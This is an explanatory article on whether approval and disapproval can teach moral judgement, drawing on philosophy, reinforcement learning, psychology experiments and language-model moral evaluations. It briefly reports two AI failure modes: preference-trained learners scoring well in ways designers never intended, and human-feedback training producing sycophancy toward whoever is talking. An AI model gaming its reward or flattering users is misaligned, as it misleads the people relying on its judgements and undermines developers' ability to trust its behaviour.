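# Learning moral judgement from feedback: can approval and disapproval teach moral reasoning?

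## What is moral feedback, and what would count as learning to reason morally?

Moral feedback is any response to a learner's action or judgement that bears on whether that action or judgement was right. A parent's frown is moral feedback, and so is the score a computer program receives after answering a question about lying. People teach both children and machines this way, and much of the feedback they give amounts to only "good" or "bad". The question of how much a machine can learn from such feedback alone is about as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, and he thought that punishments and rewards "can at best be a part of the teaching process".

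His reason was that if the teacher has no other way of reaching the pupil, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing's example was "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who had to discover the text by guessing, as in the game Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. One yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so picking out one word from a thousand takes about ten answers (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). A poem of two hundred words would take about two thousand answers, though it can be read aloud in a couple of minutes.

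So Turing wanted "unemotional" channels alongside reward and punishment. The teacher would use reward and punishment to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, then use that language to teach the rest. Orders can convey more than reward and punishment alone, but an order like "do your homework" still doesn't tell the pupil why to obey it. This lack of reasons is a separate problem when teaching right and wrong.

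### A promise broken twice

A girl borrows a book from a friend and promises to return it on Friday. On Friday it's raining, and she stays at home to watch a film. "Bad," says her father. Weeks later she makes the same promise about another book. This time she sets out, finds an injured cyclist in the road, waits with him until the ambulance comes, and never gets to her friend's house. "Fine," says her father.

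Any adult can see what made the difference, but only by using knowledge that the words "bad" and "fine" don't contain. The two Fridays also differ in the weather, whether she left the house, and whether she had a nice time. "You may break a promise if somebody urgently needs help" fits both verdicts, but so do "you may break a promise if you at least set out to keep it" and "you may break a promise if you don't enjoy breaking it". Any finite set of verdicts fits many different rules, which philosophers call underdetermination, so a learner who hears only "bad" and "fine" has to choose among the rules with the help of something it already had.

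Even people who agree on the verdict may disagree about the reason. The story follows a case from the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, who imagined breaking a promise to meet a friend, for some trivial purpose, in order to help the victims of an accident. Ross had no doubt that he would be justified. On the theory of his contemporary G. E. Moore, that is because helping produces more good than turning up would. Ross thought it was because there are two duties in play, keeping promises and relieving distress, and here relieving distress is "more of a duty". (He called them *prima facie* duties: each would settle the matter if nothing else of moral weight stood against it.)

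"Fine" fits both explanations, but it rules out the view Ross ascribed to Kant, that the duty to keep a promise never gives way to the duty to relieve distress. To separate Ross from Moore, we need a case where keeping the promise and helping somebody else would do exactly equal good. Ross would keep the promise without hesitating, but on Moore's theory he would have no duty to choose that over helping.

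### How much each signal carries

The girl's father has more at his disposal than one word. Here are the main kinds of signal, starting with those that carry least about right and wrong:

- Outcome feedback: she sees what her act led to, with no one approving or disapproving. Her friend has nothing to study from that weekend, or the cyclist recovers.
- Verdict feedback: "bad", a smile, a reward of −1, seven out of ten, or a preference ("this answer is better than that one"). A number adds how good or bad the act was, and a preference only ranks two things. Neither names a consideration.
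- A demonstration: she watches her older brother stop for the cyclist. That picks out one act from everything he could have done, but she still has to work out what he was responding to.
- Reason-carrying feedback: "That was bad, because she was counting on the book and you only wanted to watch a film."
- A stated principle: "Keep your promises unless somebody urgently needs your help." This reaches Fridays that haven't happened yet.

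The order is rough. An outcome can hold far more detail than a one-word verdict, but it has no moral label. A principle's usefulness depends on its wording, and Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. His example was a driver who sees a red and a green light at the same time.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, arranged the methods for machines along a similar line. At one end, programmers write the rules. At the other, an algorithm infers people's preferences from their behaviour or feedback. Most of the work they reviewed sat near the two ends. Written rules are easy to inspect, but programmers struggle to define words like "harm", and two rules may conflict. Inferred preferences adapt better to new situations, but they require many examples, and the learner may score well in ways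 its designers never wanted. The three researchers favoured mixtures of the two approaches, such as training a language model with the help of written principles.

### What a machine does with a verdict

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one value affects the next, and a large network has billions of weights. To get a moral judgement from a network, a programmer might encode the description of an act as numbers, feed them in, and read off a score between 0 (bad) and 1 (fine). A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and produces likely continuations.

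Training means adjusting the network's weights. In the simplest case, the training program compares the network's score with the score the teacher wanted, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It does this many times, without anyone writing a rule into the network. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

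In reinforcement learning, the learner tries something and receives a reward or a punishment, without being shown the desired answer. Rewarded acts become more likely and punished acts less likely. (As Turing remarked, this does not require the machine to have feelings.) Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's opinions of the model's answers, often expressed as a choice between two of them.

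Generalisation is how a learner treats cases outside its training, and even a very small network can generalise wrongly from the two Fridays. Suppose the network has two inputs, "somebody is hurt" and "an ambulance comes", both 0 on the rainy Friday and both 1 on the other. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero, and because the inputs always match, training changes the weights equally until each is one half. The network then scores the rainy Friday 0 and the other 1, so it gets both verdicts exactly right. But for an injured cyclist on an empty road with no ambulance coming, it gives 0.5, halfway to "bad", even though the girl's help matters more than before. Unlike this toy network, a language model has also learned from an enormous amount of text, but nothing in the verdicts themselves prevents the mistake.

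### Judging, reasoning and doing

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. Moral reasoning is reaching or revising such a judgement by weighing the considerations that bear on it. Moral behaviour is what the learner then does. A learner can easily make a judgement without reasoning, or act against it. The girl may call it wrong to stay at home just because she has heard her father say so, and she may judge it wrong and stay at home anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) reserves "reasoning" for explicit thinking in which people let their assessment of the reasons guide them. It also allows that we reason tacitly, and that it may be a mistake to stop and deliberate in an emergency, so someone who runs straight to the cyclist isn't a worse moral thinker for doing so.

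Language models also show the gap between judging and doing. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that test the ethics of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) report that how well a model understands moral concepts does not predict how well it behaves.

Researchers now often distinguish between moral performance and moral competence. In 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues there and at several universities published a proposal in *Nature* on how to evaluate moral competence in language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The worry is that a model has been trained on nearly every moral test question ever published, along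 with the commentary, so a good answer may just repeat that material. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that the proposal calls this the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

Some people think competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current language models don't have competence in this sense. This definition is reasonable, but it makes competence much harder to test for, and the usual tests look only at verdicts and stated reasons.

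### Five tests, and the quarrels over them

An obvious test is whether the learner can correctly judge an unfamiliar case, such as that of a girl who promised to telephone at six, when the neighbour's kitchen turned out to be on fire. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and his co-authors surveyed, 68 tested verdicts, but 66 used fixed sets of cases, which may have been in newer models' training data. The DeepMind proposal asks for fresh cases, including one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, designed so that a model can't succeed just by giving the answer its questioner seems to want.

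Someone also has to decide which answers are right. In 52 of the papers, the researchers marked models against reference answers from crowds or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, and they would rather ask whether a verdict is reasonable and consistent with the learner's other verdicts. Their objection is much stronger for assisted dying than for the rainy Friday example.

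Another test is whether the verdict can change when a morally relevant fact changes, for example if the cyclist is unhurt and only wants to chat. A related test is whether the verdict stays the same when only the wording or the order of the facts changes. In May's example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually all right as part of a surprise party, and it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Neither test shows much alone, because a learner that answers "bad" to every broken promise will pass the second, and one that tosses a coin will change its verdict about half the time when a relevant fact changes.

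Language models can change their answers when the wording or format of a question changes. UAB Reporter quotes the proposal on models that gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. People are inconsistent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the order in which scenarios appear affects moral thinking, even among professional philosophers. Anyone who takes such inconsistency as proof that a machine can't reason morally would have to say the same of those philosophers. It seems more sensible to treat the wording test as a measure of how reliably a learner reasons than of whether it reasons at all.

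There are also exceptions. Returning what you borrowed is usually good, but not if you learn that the lender stole it. Levine's *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* credits this example to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls "not unusual". The girl is excused if there is an injured cyclist, but perhaps not if two paramedics are already kneeling beside him and she stays to watch.

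How to interpret this test depends on an unsettled argument between particularists and generalists. Dancy holds that a fact which counts as a reason in one case may count for nothing in another, or count the opposite way, and he and other particularists doubt that morality comes down to principles. Generalists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), that reasons may shift with context in a regular way that somebody could write down. If the generalists are right, handling exceptions well is a sign that the learner has grasped the pattern, but if the particularists are right, there may be no pattern to grasp, and a learner could judge many exceptions correctly without having a rule for the next one.

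The remaining test is whether a learner can give reasons and respond to them. Checking the chain of reasoning is "a necessary precondition" for any claim that a model can reason, argues *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), and about half of the surveyed papers now ask for justifications. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, split the job into parts: spotting the relevant features, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. They complain that most test cases come with the relevant features already picked out. (The story of the two Fridays has the same flaw, since the words "lying injured" do the noticing for the reader.)

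Stated reasons can make moral reasoning look better or worse than it is. People who are sure of a moral verdict often can't give a reason for it, but they may still have had one. Marks for good reasons also depend heavily on the marker. In MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with marking criteria by philosophers, 13 models averaged about 71%. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had two language models rewrite the 44% of criteria that were too narrow by the benchmark's own standard, and the average rose to 89%. When asked to write the criteria themselves, three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86%, which suggests either that this knowledge is easy to acquire or that listing considerations is an easy test. Zhu and Lazar leave open whether the models judge *for* the right sort of reasons.

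Responding to reasons is harder to fake, in principle, because a tester can tell the learner something new that matters and see whether its verdict changes. But training on human approval can also teach a model to agree with whoever is talking, which *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* calls sycophancy. The tester therefore needs to give bad reasons as well as good ones. If the girl's father says that the promise didn't count because the book had a blue cover, the learner should still answer "bad".

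## How can approval and disapproval alone shape moral judgement?

Suppose the girl's father only ever says "bad" or "fine". The oldest account of how those words could teach her is associationism, the view that people learn by linking things they experience together, without needing to grasp any rules. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that one idea brings another to mind when the two are alike, occurred close together, or are cause and effect. He also thought that people feel right and wrong more than they judge them, but that praise and blame couldn't create this feeling from nothing. Parents and politicians can extend it to new cases, he wrote, but "nature must furnish the materials", and without them a word like "praiseworthy" would mean no more to us than a word in an unknown language.

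In *Observations on Man* (1749), the physician David Hartley argued that the moral sense is a product of association. On his account, a child who gets praise and treats for being kind comes to associate those pleasures with kindness, until kindness pleases her even when she expects no reward. In the same way, a miser comes to love money that he first wanted for what it would buy.

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner explained moral judgement through reinforcement, without appealing to ideas. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued that people who call a thing good or bad are classifying it by its reinforcing effects, meaning its power to make the behaviour before it more or less frequent. Hans Eysenck, in *Crime and Personality* (1964), treated conscience as conditioned fear. If a parent smacks a child for hitting his brother, the child comes to fear hitting, much as Pavlov's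 dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. Later, just thinking about hitting brings the fear back, and holding off brings relief. Eysenck thought that people who are harder to condition are more likely to become criminals.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, still defends this view. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and have passed on norms that way. The paper defines a norm as only a regularity in behaviour. This makes the claim easier to believe, but such a regularity falls well short of a judgement about what people ought to do.

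### One number, and how it changes

Modern versions of the idea replace the link with a number, V, which is the value the learner has stored for an act. After each try the learner compares V with the reward r that actually came, and moves V part of the way towards it:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the value.

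If the girl starts with no view about breaking promises (V = 0), her father's "bad" counts as −1, and α is 0.2, then V after the first "bad" is 0 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0) = −0.2. After the second it is −0.2 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.2) = −0.36, and after the third it is −0.488. Each "bad" changes V less than the one before because she expects it more.

Then the father loses interest. She breaks three more promises, nobody comments, and r is 0 each time. V rises to −0.39, then −0.31, then about −0.25, so three unpunished repetitions undo roughly half the effect of the three punishments. After ten, V would be about −0.05 and the habit would be almost gone.

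However, V only changes when she breaks a promise. If a value of −0.488 stops her from ever breaking one again, she never finds out that her father no longer minds, and V stays the same for life. The rule therefore predicts that after punishment stops, strong aversions will last because the learner never tests them, while weak ones will fade through unpunished lapses. Real learners don't follow this rule exactly. Pavlov found that a conditioned response that had died out could return after a rest, so his dogs can't simply have overwritten the old value.

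The rule also doesn't record why the father objected. V is a running average of rewards, with recent ones counting most, so it would be −0.488 whether he cared about the friend, the book or his reputation with the neighbours.

### Approval without an audience

Most people who keep their promises don't gradually stop once they leave home, even though they must get away with a fair number of small lapses. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, offers an explanation that stays within the reinforcement tradition. He thinks the human brain has a built-in "approval reward", which makes it feel good when friends and people we admire seem pleased with us or with what we are doing, and bad when they seem displeased.

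Byrnes adds that merely imagining their reaction is enough to produce a reward. In the companion post, *Social drives 1*, he notes that most research on reinforcement learning in AI doesn't allow for rewards that come from thinking alone. The imagined reward is much weaker than the real one, but it takes no effort and comes immediately. Byrnes guesses that some people give themselves this reward 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he identifies part of what they feel as pride.

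In the rule, r is then no longer 0 when the father is out of the room. Suppose picturing his face makes r −0.3. Three unwitnessed lapses now raise V from −0.488 to only about −0.40, and V never rises above −0.3 however many more follow. An aversion like that could last a lifetime, as long as she still cares what he thinks. Byrnes includes the same condition when he observes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds.

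A reader commenting on the post objected that approval could sustain the practice of punishing others but not start it. If everybody already knows that people punish what they disapprove of, scolding a liar shows that you value honesty and can earn approval. But if nobody has ever seen this done, nobody expects approval for it, so nobody starts. Byrnes replied that the practice could grow out of ordinary selfish anger, such as when one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, their parents must choose, and the sisters get angry with each other. Displaying anger becomes a way to win approval only after people have learned from such scenes that anger at someone signals dislike of what that person is doing. The reader found this plausible, though it means the practice starts from something other than approval.

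This account has a more basic difficulty as a theory of moral judgement. Byrnes lists honesty, ruthlessness, tidiness, skateboarding and baggy jeans among the things that approval can teach, all through the same mechanism. That mechanism might explain why a girl wants to be honest, but it can't by itself explain why she thinks lying is wrong and skinny jeans are merely embarrassing. The biology is also conjecture so far. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, nobody has identified the groups of neurons he has in mind, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) he still considers it hard to explain how an inborn drive could attach to concepts that each brain has to learn for itself.

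### Bad acts and bad results

The updating rule above is an example of model-free learning, in which the learner judges an act only by a value stored from past results. A model-based learner uses a picture of how the world works to predict what an act will lead to, and then values that outcome. On the rainy Friday, a model-free girl feels uneasy about breaking a promise, while a model-based girl thinks of her friend with no book to study from. If the model-based girl learns that her friend has bought another copy, her view can change at once. The model-free value would not change until new rewards or punishments updated it.

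In 2013 two psychologists, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, separately applied this distinction to morality. They proposed that people acquire their aversion to certain acts in themselves through model-free learning, and their concern for outcomes through model-based learning. The proposal helps explain why many people find it distressing to point a fake gun at someone and pull the trigger. They know that nothing will happen, so their distress is presumably a response to the act itself.

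The best-known application is to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five workers, and the only thing heavy enough to stop it is a large man on a footbridge. People are much less willing to approve of pushing him off by hand than of flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, even though the same man dies and the same five live. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) explains this difference using three systems that each assign values to the choices. The model-based system compares one death with five and favours killing the man in both cases. The model-free system values actions by their past results, which have generally been bad for pushing people but not for flipping switches. The Pavlovian system is an inborn reflex to hold back when something horrible is about to happen, and it reacts more strongly to a shove, with its screams and frightened face. The three values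 are added together, and the total determines how likely each choice is.

Hardly anyone has pushed a man off a bridge, but Crockett suggests other ways people could learn to assign a negative value to pushing. Small children push each other, which leads to punishment and tears. They also watch others do it, and their parents tell them what happens to people who get pushed. Finally, the model-based system can simulate trials and use the results to retrain the model-free values. This explanation is sensible, but it involves much more than approval and disapproval. A parent who warns that "he could crack his head" has given a reason, even if years later the child feels only a twinge at the thought of pushing.

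Crockett also warned against simply equating rule-following morality with model-free learning. People judge it worse to drop the man through the trapdoor so that his body stops the trolley than to divert the trolley on to a side track where he happens to be standing. Both acts consist of flipping a switch, so the value learned for that action can't explain the difference. She suggests that people stop following a line of thought when it reaches something awful. In the side-track case, the man's death and the rescue are on separate branches of thought, so people can ignore the death and still count the five survivors. In the trapdoor case, the five survive because of his death, so anyone who stops thinking at that point never considers the rescue.

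### Shocks for a stranger

Both are proposals about where moral judgements come from, not experiments on learning. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) ran a learning experiment, reported in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. Participants (36 in the final analysis) tried to avoid moderately painful electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. At the end, the person concerned received a tenth of the shocks that had accumulated.

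In each round, the participant first picked one of two pictures. Each picture led to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other picture's zone the rest of the time. In the zone, the participant made another choice between two pictures, which was followed by a shock or no shock. The chances of a shock changed gradually, so participants always had something to learn.

The unusual routes reveal how a person is learning. Say that picture A normally leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to yellow, and the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner stops choosing A because it led to a shock. A model-based learner works out that yellow is currently dangerous and that the other picture usually leads there, so she sticks with A.

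People used both model-free and model-based learning. On a scale from 0 (wholly model-free) to 1 (wholly model-based), they averaged 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. The gap arose because they abandoned a choice more readily after a shock to the stranger than after a shock to themselves, whether or not the choice was really to blame. After a painless round, their behaviour did not detectably differ between the two conditions, so it is unlikely that they were just paying less attention when protecting the stranger.

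The results were mixed on whether this was related to participants' moral judgements. Participants who more firmly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to rely more on model-free learning for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as the 2013 proposals would suggest. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts, which varied in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to carry out. If the proposals are right, model-free learning should be linked to judgements that follow the unpleasantness of the act. Lockwood and colleagues found no significant link of that kind, but they did find stronger signs of model-free learning in people whose judgements followed the suffering. As the researchers point out, a model-free learner responds directly to recent outcomes, so pairing model-free learning with acts and model-based learning with outcomes was perhaps too simple.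 Both results are weak evidence, because the study had 36 participants and the correlations were exploratory.

The participants were learning which picture led to pain. They didn't need to be taught that hurting a stranger is bad, and nobody in the experiment approved or disapproved of anything they did.

### "Correct", thirty times

One experiment used verdict feedback in a nearly pure form. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, told participants that kidnappers were holding two groups of strangers and would release whichever group the participant chose and kill the other. Each group appeared as a picture of one face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the pips. Both groups always had the same number of people, but one picture spread them over more pips.

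The researchers made up two rules, which they did not tell participants. For some participants the "correct" choice was always the die with fewer pips, and for others it was the die with more. In each of thirty rounds, participants chose from a pair, saw "correct" or "incorrect", and then clicked on the right answer. This last click was practice and added no information, since with only two options "incorrect" already reveals the answer. A control group made the same choices without feedback.

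People learned the rules very well from feedback. Of the 130 people in the experiment, 86 received feedback. Those who had to find the fewer-pips rule followed it in about 94% of their choices during training and about 97% of twenty further choices without feedback. The more-pips group did not differ significantly in how consistently it learned its rule. The controls, who received no feedback, picked the die with more pips about two times in three.

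People will decide who lives by counting spots on a die if someone keeps telling them it's correct, but this doesn't show that they think it's morally right. The groups were equal in size, so participants had no other basis for choosing, and following the feedback had no downside. Kusev and colleagues didn't ask whether it would be wrong to save the group with more spots, and they accept that the same rules would work in a task with no moral content.

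Their second experiment, with 240 new participants, gave people a reason to disobey the rule they had learned. Training was the same, but in the later choices one group was larger than the other. Following the rule meant saving the larger group for half of the trained participants and the smaller group for the other half. The table shows how often people saved the larger group.

| What participants had learned | Larger group on the die with fewer pips | Larger group on the die with more pips |
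|---|---|---|
| A rule that agreed with saving more people | 96% | 97% |
| No rule (no feedback) | 89% | 85% |
| A rule that conflicted with saving more people | 66% | 67% |

Kusev and colleagues stress that people chose to save more lives over following the rule, which they did in two choices out of three. A learner that had learned only to value "fewer pips" would have let the larger group die every time. The bottom row is at least as important. It shows that thirty rounds of "correct" and "incorrect" about an arbitrary pattern were enough to make people sacrifice the larger group in about a third of their choices, two or three times as often as people with no training. Individuals also varied widely. The more consistently someone had followed the rule in training, the less often they saved the larger group afterwards (correlations of −0.63 and −0.71). The researchers take these correlations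 as a sign that people switched away from the rule, but the plainer reading is that the people who learned the rule best were the most likely to keep following it.

### Learning from how things turned out

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) studied a choice between two ways of deciding that were already familiar, unlike the dice rule, which was new to everybody. They ran four experiments with a total of 2,328 people, who faced 13 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, participants are halfway up a rope ladder on a sinking ferry in 1987, and a man below them, frozen with fear, is blocking the way for everyone else. A moral rule forbids pushing him off, but cost-benefit reasoning recommends it. Cost-benefit reasoning here roughly means considering how many people are affected and how likely each result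 is.

After every decision, the participants read what happened. For half of them, cost-benefit reasoning always led to a good outcome. If they pushed the man, he drowned and the others climbed to safety, and if they didn't, everyone below died. For the other half, following the rule always led to a good outcome. If they held back, the man soon stumbled and fell on his own and the way was clear, and if they pushed him, his foot caught and he took the ladder down with him. They then rated the outcome from −100 to +100 and moved on to a different dilemma.

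This is outcome feedback, and the researchers expressly set it apart from praise and criticism. In the later experiments they even took the word "feedback" out of a question in the instructions, in case people thought they were being marked. (Good outcomes did appear in green and bad ones in red, which is not so far from a mark.)

In the first experiment, which 387 people completed, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last in the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded. In the group where rules succeeded, it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The later experiments found the same pattern. These are substantial shifts for about twenty minutes of reading, but in the last dilemma nearly a third of the first group still followed the rule, and over two-fifths of the second still chose the cost-benefit option.

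#### Acts or strategies?

If someone pushes the man and the passengers live, she may learn either that intervening is better than standing by or that weighing costs and benefits is better than following rules. Maier and colleagues designed the dilemmas to distinguish these lessons. In eight of them, the proposed act was the cost-benefit option, like pushing the man, and in the other five it was what the moral rule required, such as quitting a job at a laboratory that tests on animals. Anyone who had learned only to say "yes" would answer those five wrongly.

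The researchers then fitted several mathematical models to each person's choices. One of them is the rule V ← V + α(r − V) again, except that V belongs to a strategy. There is one value for cost-benefit reasoning and another for following rules, and r is the participant's own rating of the outcome divided by 100. With α = 0.2, two good outcomes rated +80 would lift the value of cost-benefit reasoning from 0 to 0.16 and then to 0.288. The chance of using that strategy next time is

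1 / (1 + e<sup>−τ(V<sub>cost-benefit</sub> − V<sub>rules</sub>)</sup>)

where τ sets how strictly the person follows the better value. If τ is 2 and the value for rules is still 0, the chance has gone up from 50% to 64%.

A model-based version counts the good and bad results of each strategy. If both counts start at two, three good results in a row raise the strategy's estimated chance of success from 1/2 to 5/7. The competing models learn in the same two ways, but about acting and not acting instead of strategies, and other models don't learn at all.

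When cost-benefit reasoning led to better outcomes, the strategy models were the best fit for 85.5% to 92.5% of people, depending on the experiment. When following rules led to better outcomes, the strategy models were the best fit for only 27.9% to 41.9%, and the models of acting and not acting did better. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because cost-benefit reasoning is one strategy, whereas "follow the rules" covers many. The relevant rule changed from dilemma to dilemma, so learning to trust "don't kill" would not teach someone anything about fraud.

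The explanation is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison. Neither kind of model fits a person who learned specifically about "don't kill". The alternative to the strategy-learning model used one shared value for all the acts in the experiment, from pushing a man off a ladder to resigning from a job, which is a crude picture of how anyone learns about acts. When the strategy model fits better, we know that many people learned something more general than "do it" or "don't", but not how general.

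#### How far the lesson carried

If people learned about strategies, what they learned should carry over to other situations, and to some extent it did. Participants who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed agreed more afterwards with general statements in favour of harming some people to help a greater number. In the second experiment, they also gave more real money to a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, donating an average of £97.70 out of £200, compared with £86.73 in the other group. That difference was only just statistically significant. In the third experiment, which was twice the size, the researchers detected no average effect on donations, but they did find one among people whose earlier choices showed strategy learning.

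Participants might have guessed what the experimenters wanted, so in the fourth experiment the follow-up questions came about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by a different university. Only 2.4% of people thought they had met any of the researchers before, and the analysis excluded them. Strategy learners still showed the effects in both their opinions and their donations. Nobody has tested whether any effect remains after a week.

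Participants' moral ratings changed less than their choices. Before each decision, they rated how morally right the proposed act would be. In the second experiment these ratings showed no significant drift in either group, although pooling the studies did reveal an overall effect. Some participants may have rated the act itself, regardless of its consequences. Still, the strongest evidence here concerns choices, which people can change without changing their minds about what is right.

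### The runaway wagon

Maier and colleagues found signs that the learning was model-based. Participants' predictions for new dilemmas matched the outcomes they had seen, while their discomfort at imagining firing a prop gun on stage didn't depend on their experimental group. But the study's dilemmas were poorly suited to distinguishing model-based from model-free learning, so several of the same researchers designed a better test. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues combined a moral dilemma with the two-step method from the shock experiment.

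Participants in one experiment chose whether to send a runaway wagon full of explosives and germs left or right. On the left track it heads for a reservoir, where it may give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of those who catch it. On the right it may kill a colleague repairing a track that the authorities have closed. Going left obeys the closure sign and spares the colleague, but going right puts fewer lives at risk. A faulty computer sends the wagon the opposite way to the one chosen 30% of the time, and on either track there is a chance that nobody gets hurt. The researchers analysed data from 130 participants, who each made the choice 125 times.

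Suppose someone sends the wagon right, towards the colleague, but the computer diverts it to the reservoir, where it explodes. A model-free learner lowers the value of going right, while a model-based learner lowers the value of the reservoir, say from 0 to −0.2. Going left reaches the reservoir 70% of the time and going right only 30%, so for the model-based learner left is now worth 0.7 × −0.2 = −0.14 and right is worth 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06, which makes her more inclined to go right again.

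Participants showed both patterns, and the average weight on model-based learning was 45%. But the outcome barely affected most participants' choices. When the computer worked properly, they repeated their choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. When it had failed, they repeated it 89% of the time after either outcome. Tahmasebi and colleagues also can't rule out that people were learning about a particular track, or even a particular keyboard key, because every round used the same dilemma.

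### What the adults already had

The learners in all of these experiments already had some sense of right and wrong. Before they had learned anything from what happened to the ferry passengers, about half of the participants decided by the rule and half by costs and benefits. The reward in the strategy models, r, also came from the participants. It is a person's own view of how good or bad an outcome was, and rating a passenger's drowning at −90 already requires some moral judgement.

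The dice experiment comes closest to an exception, since its rules were new. But adults can already count pips and tell at a glance which features of a picture might matter, and thirty yes-or-no answers are more than enough to pick one simple pattern out of the few that come to mind. The participants also brought with them the belief that more lives matter more, which later competed with the feedback.

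The formula for choosing a strategy has the same limit. It contains one value for cost-benefit reasoning and one for rules. Good or bad news shifts the balance between them, but no amount of training can add a third strategy. This shows that a signal carrying little information can select among ways of deciding that adults already have. Hartley and Eysenck believed that praise and blame could also build a way of making moral decisions. That remains possible, but testing it would require learners who start with much less than adults do.

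## How does a learner get from single verdicts to a rule?

Young children start with much less than those adults did, and they get little explanation. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point to research on family conversations in which parents seldom taught a moral rule outright, and when they did, mostly said things like "no!" or "don't!" Even so, three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules and can learn a new one from a single episode. They don't need a list of the cases the rule leaves out, just as a child can learn to use the word "dog" without being shown everything that isn't a dog.

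### The case for an inborn moral grammar

Moral nativism is the view that people are born with some of the structure of their moral judgements. Its defenders include the philosophers Susan Dwyer and Gilbert Harman and the legal scholar John Mikhail, who took their model from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky claimed that the speech children hear is too patchy to explain the grammar they end up with, so they must be born with part of it. Phelan, reviewing Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), says it defends the philosopher John Rawls's idea that we can usefully model moral thinking on Chomsky's account of language.

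The moral version starts from distinctions that people draw without any training in ethics. They treat doing harm as different from allowing it, and intended harm as different from harm that is only foreseen. The second distinction separates the man whose body stops the trolley from the man who happens to be standing on the side track. Hardly any parent explains these distinctions to a child. The verdicts she hears don't establish them either, because "bad" after she hits her brother fits both a rule against hitting people and a rule against letting anyone get hit. Yet nativists think that all normal children arrive at much the same distinctions, and that if neither teaching nor evidence produced them, some of the structure must be innate.

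The same verdicts fit more than one rule, so the nativists are right that every learner has to bring something besides the verdicts. But we can't tell from this underdetermination whether the learner brings an inborn moral principle, a general habit of reasoning about evidence, or an expectation picked up from rules learned earlier.

### Why three examples favour the smaller rule

In *Rational rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people learn moral rules from evidence using general-purpose statistical procedures, the most important of which is the size principle. When two candidate rules fit the examples and one covers only some of the cases the other covers, each further example that fits both makes the narrower rule more probable relative to the broader one.

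*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes out below six. Any of her dice could produce this result, but it is about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one, because a six-sided die lands below six five times in six and a ten-sided die only half the time.

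Suppose the girl from the two Fridays is choosing between two rules. The narrow rule, "don't break your promises", forbids breaking a promise on purpose and breaking one by forgetting it. The broad rule, "don't let promises get broken", forbids those two kinds of act and four more: standing by while her brother, her mother, a friend or a neighbour breaks a promise she could have got them to keep. Her father has given her three examples of wrongdoing, and in each the promise was her own.

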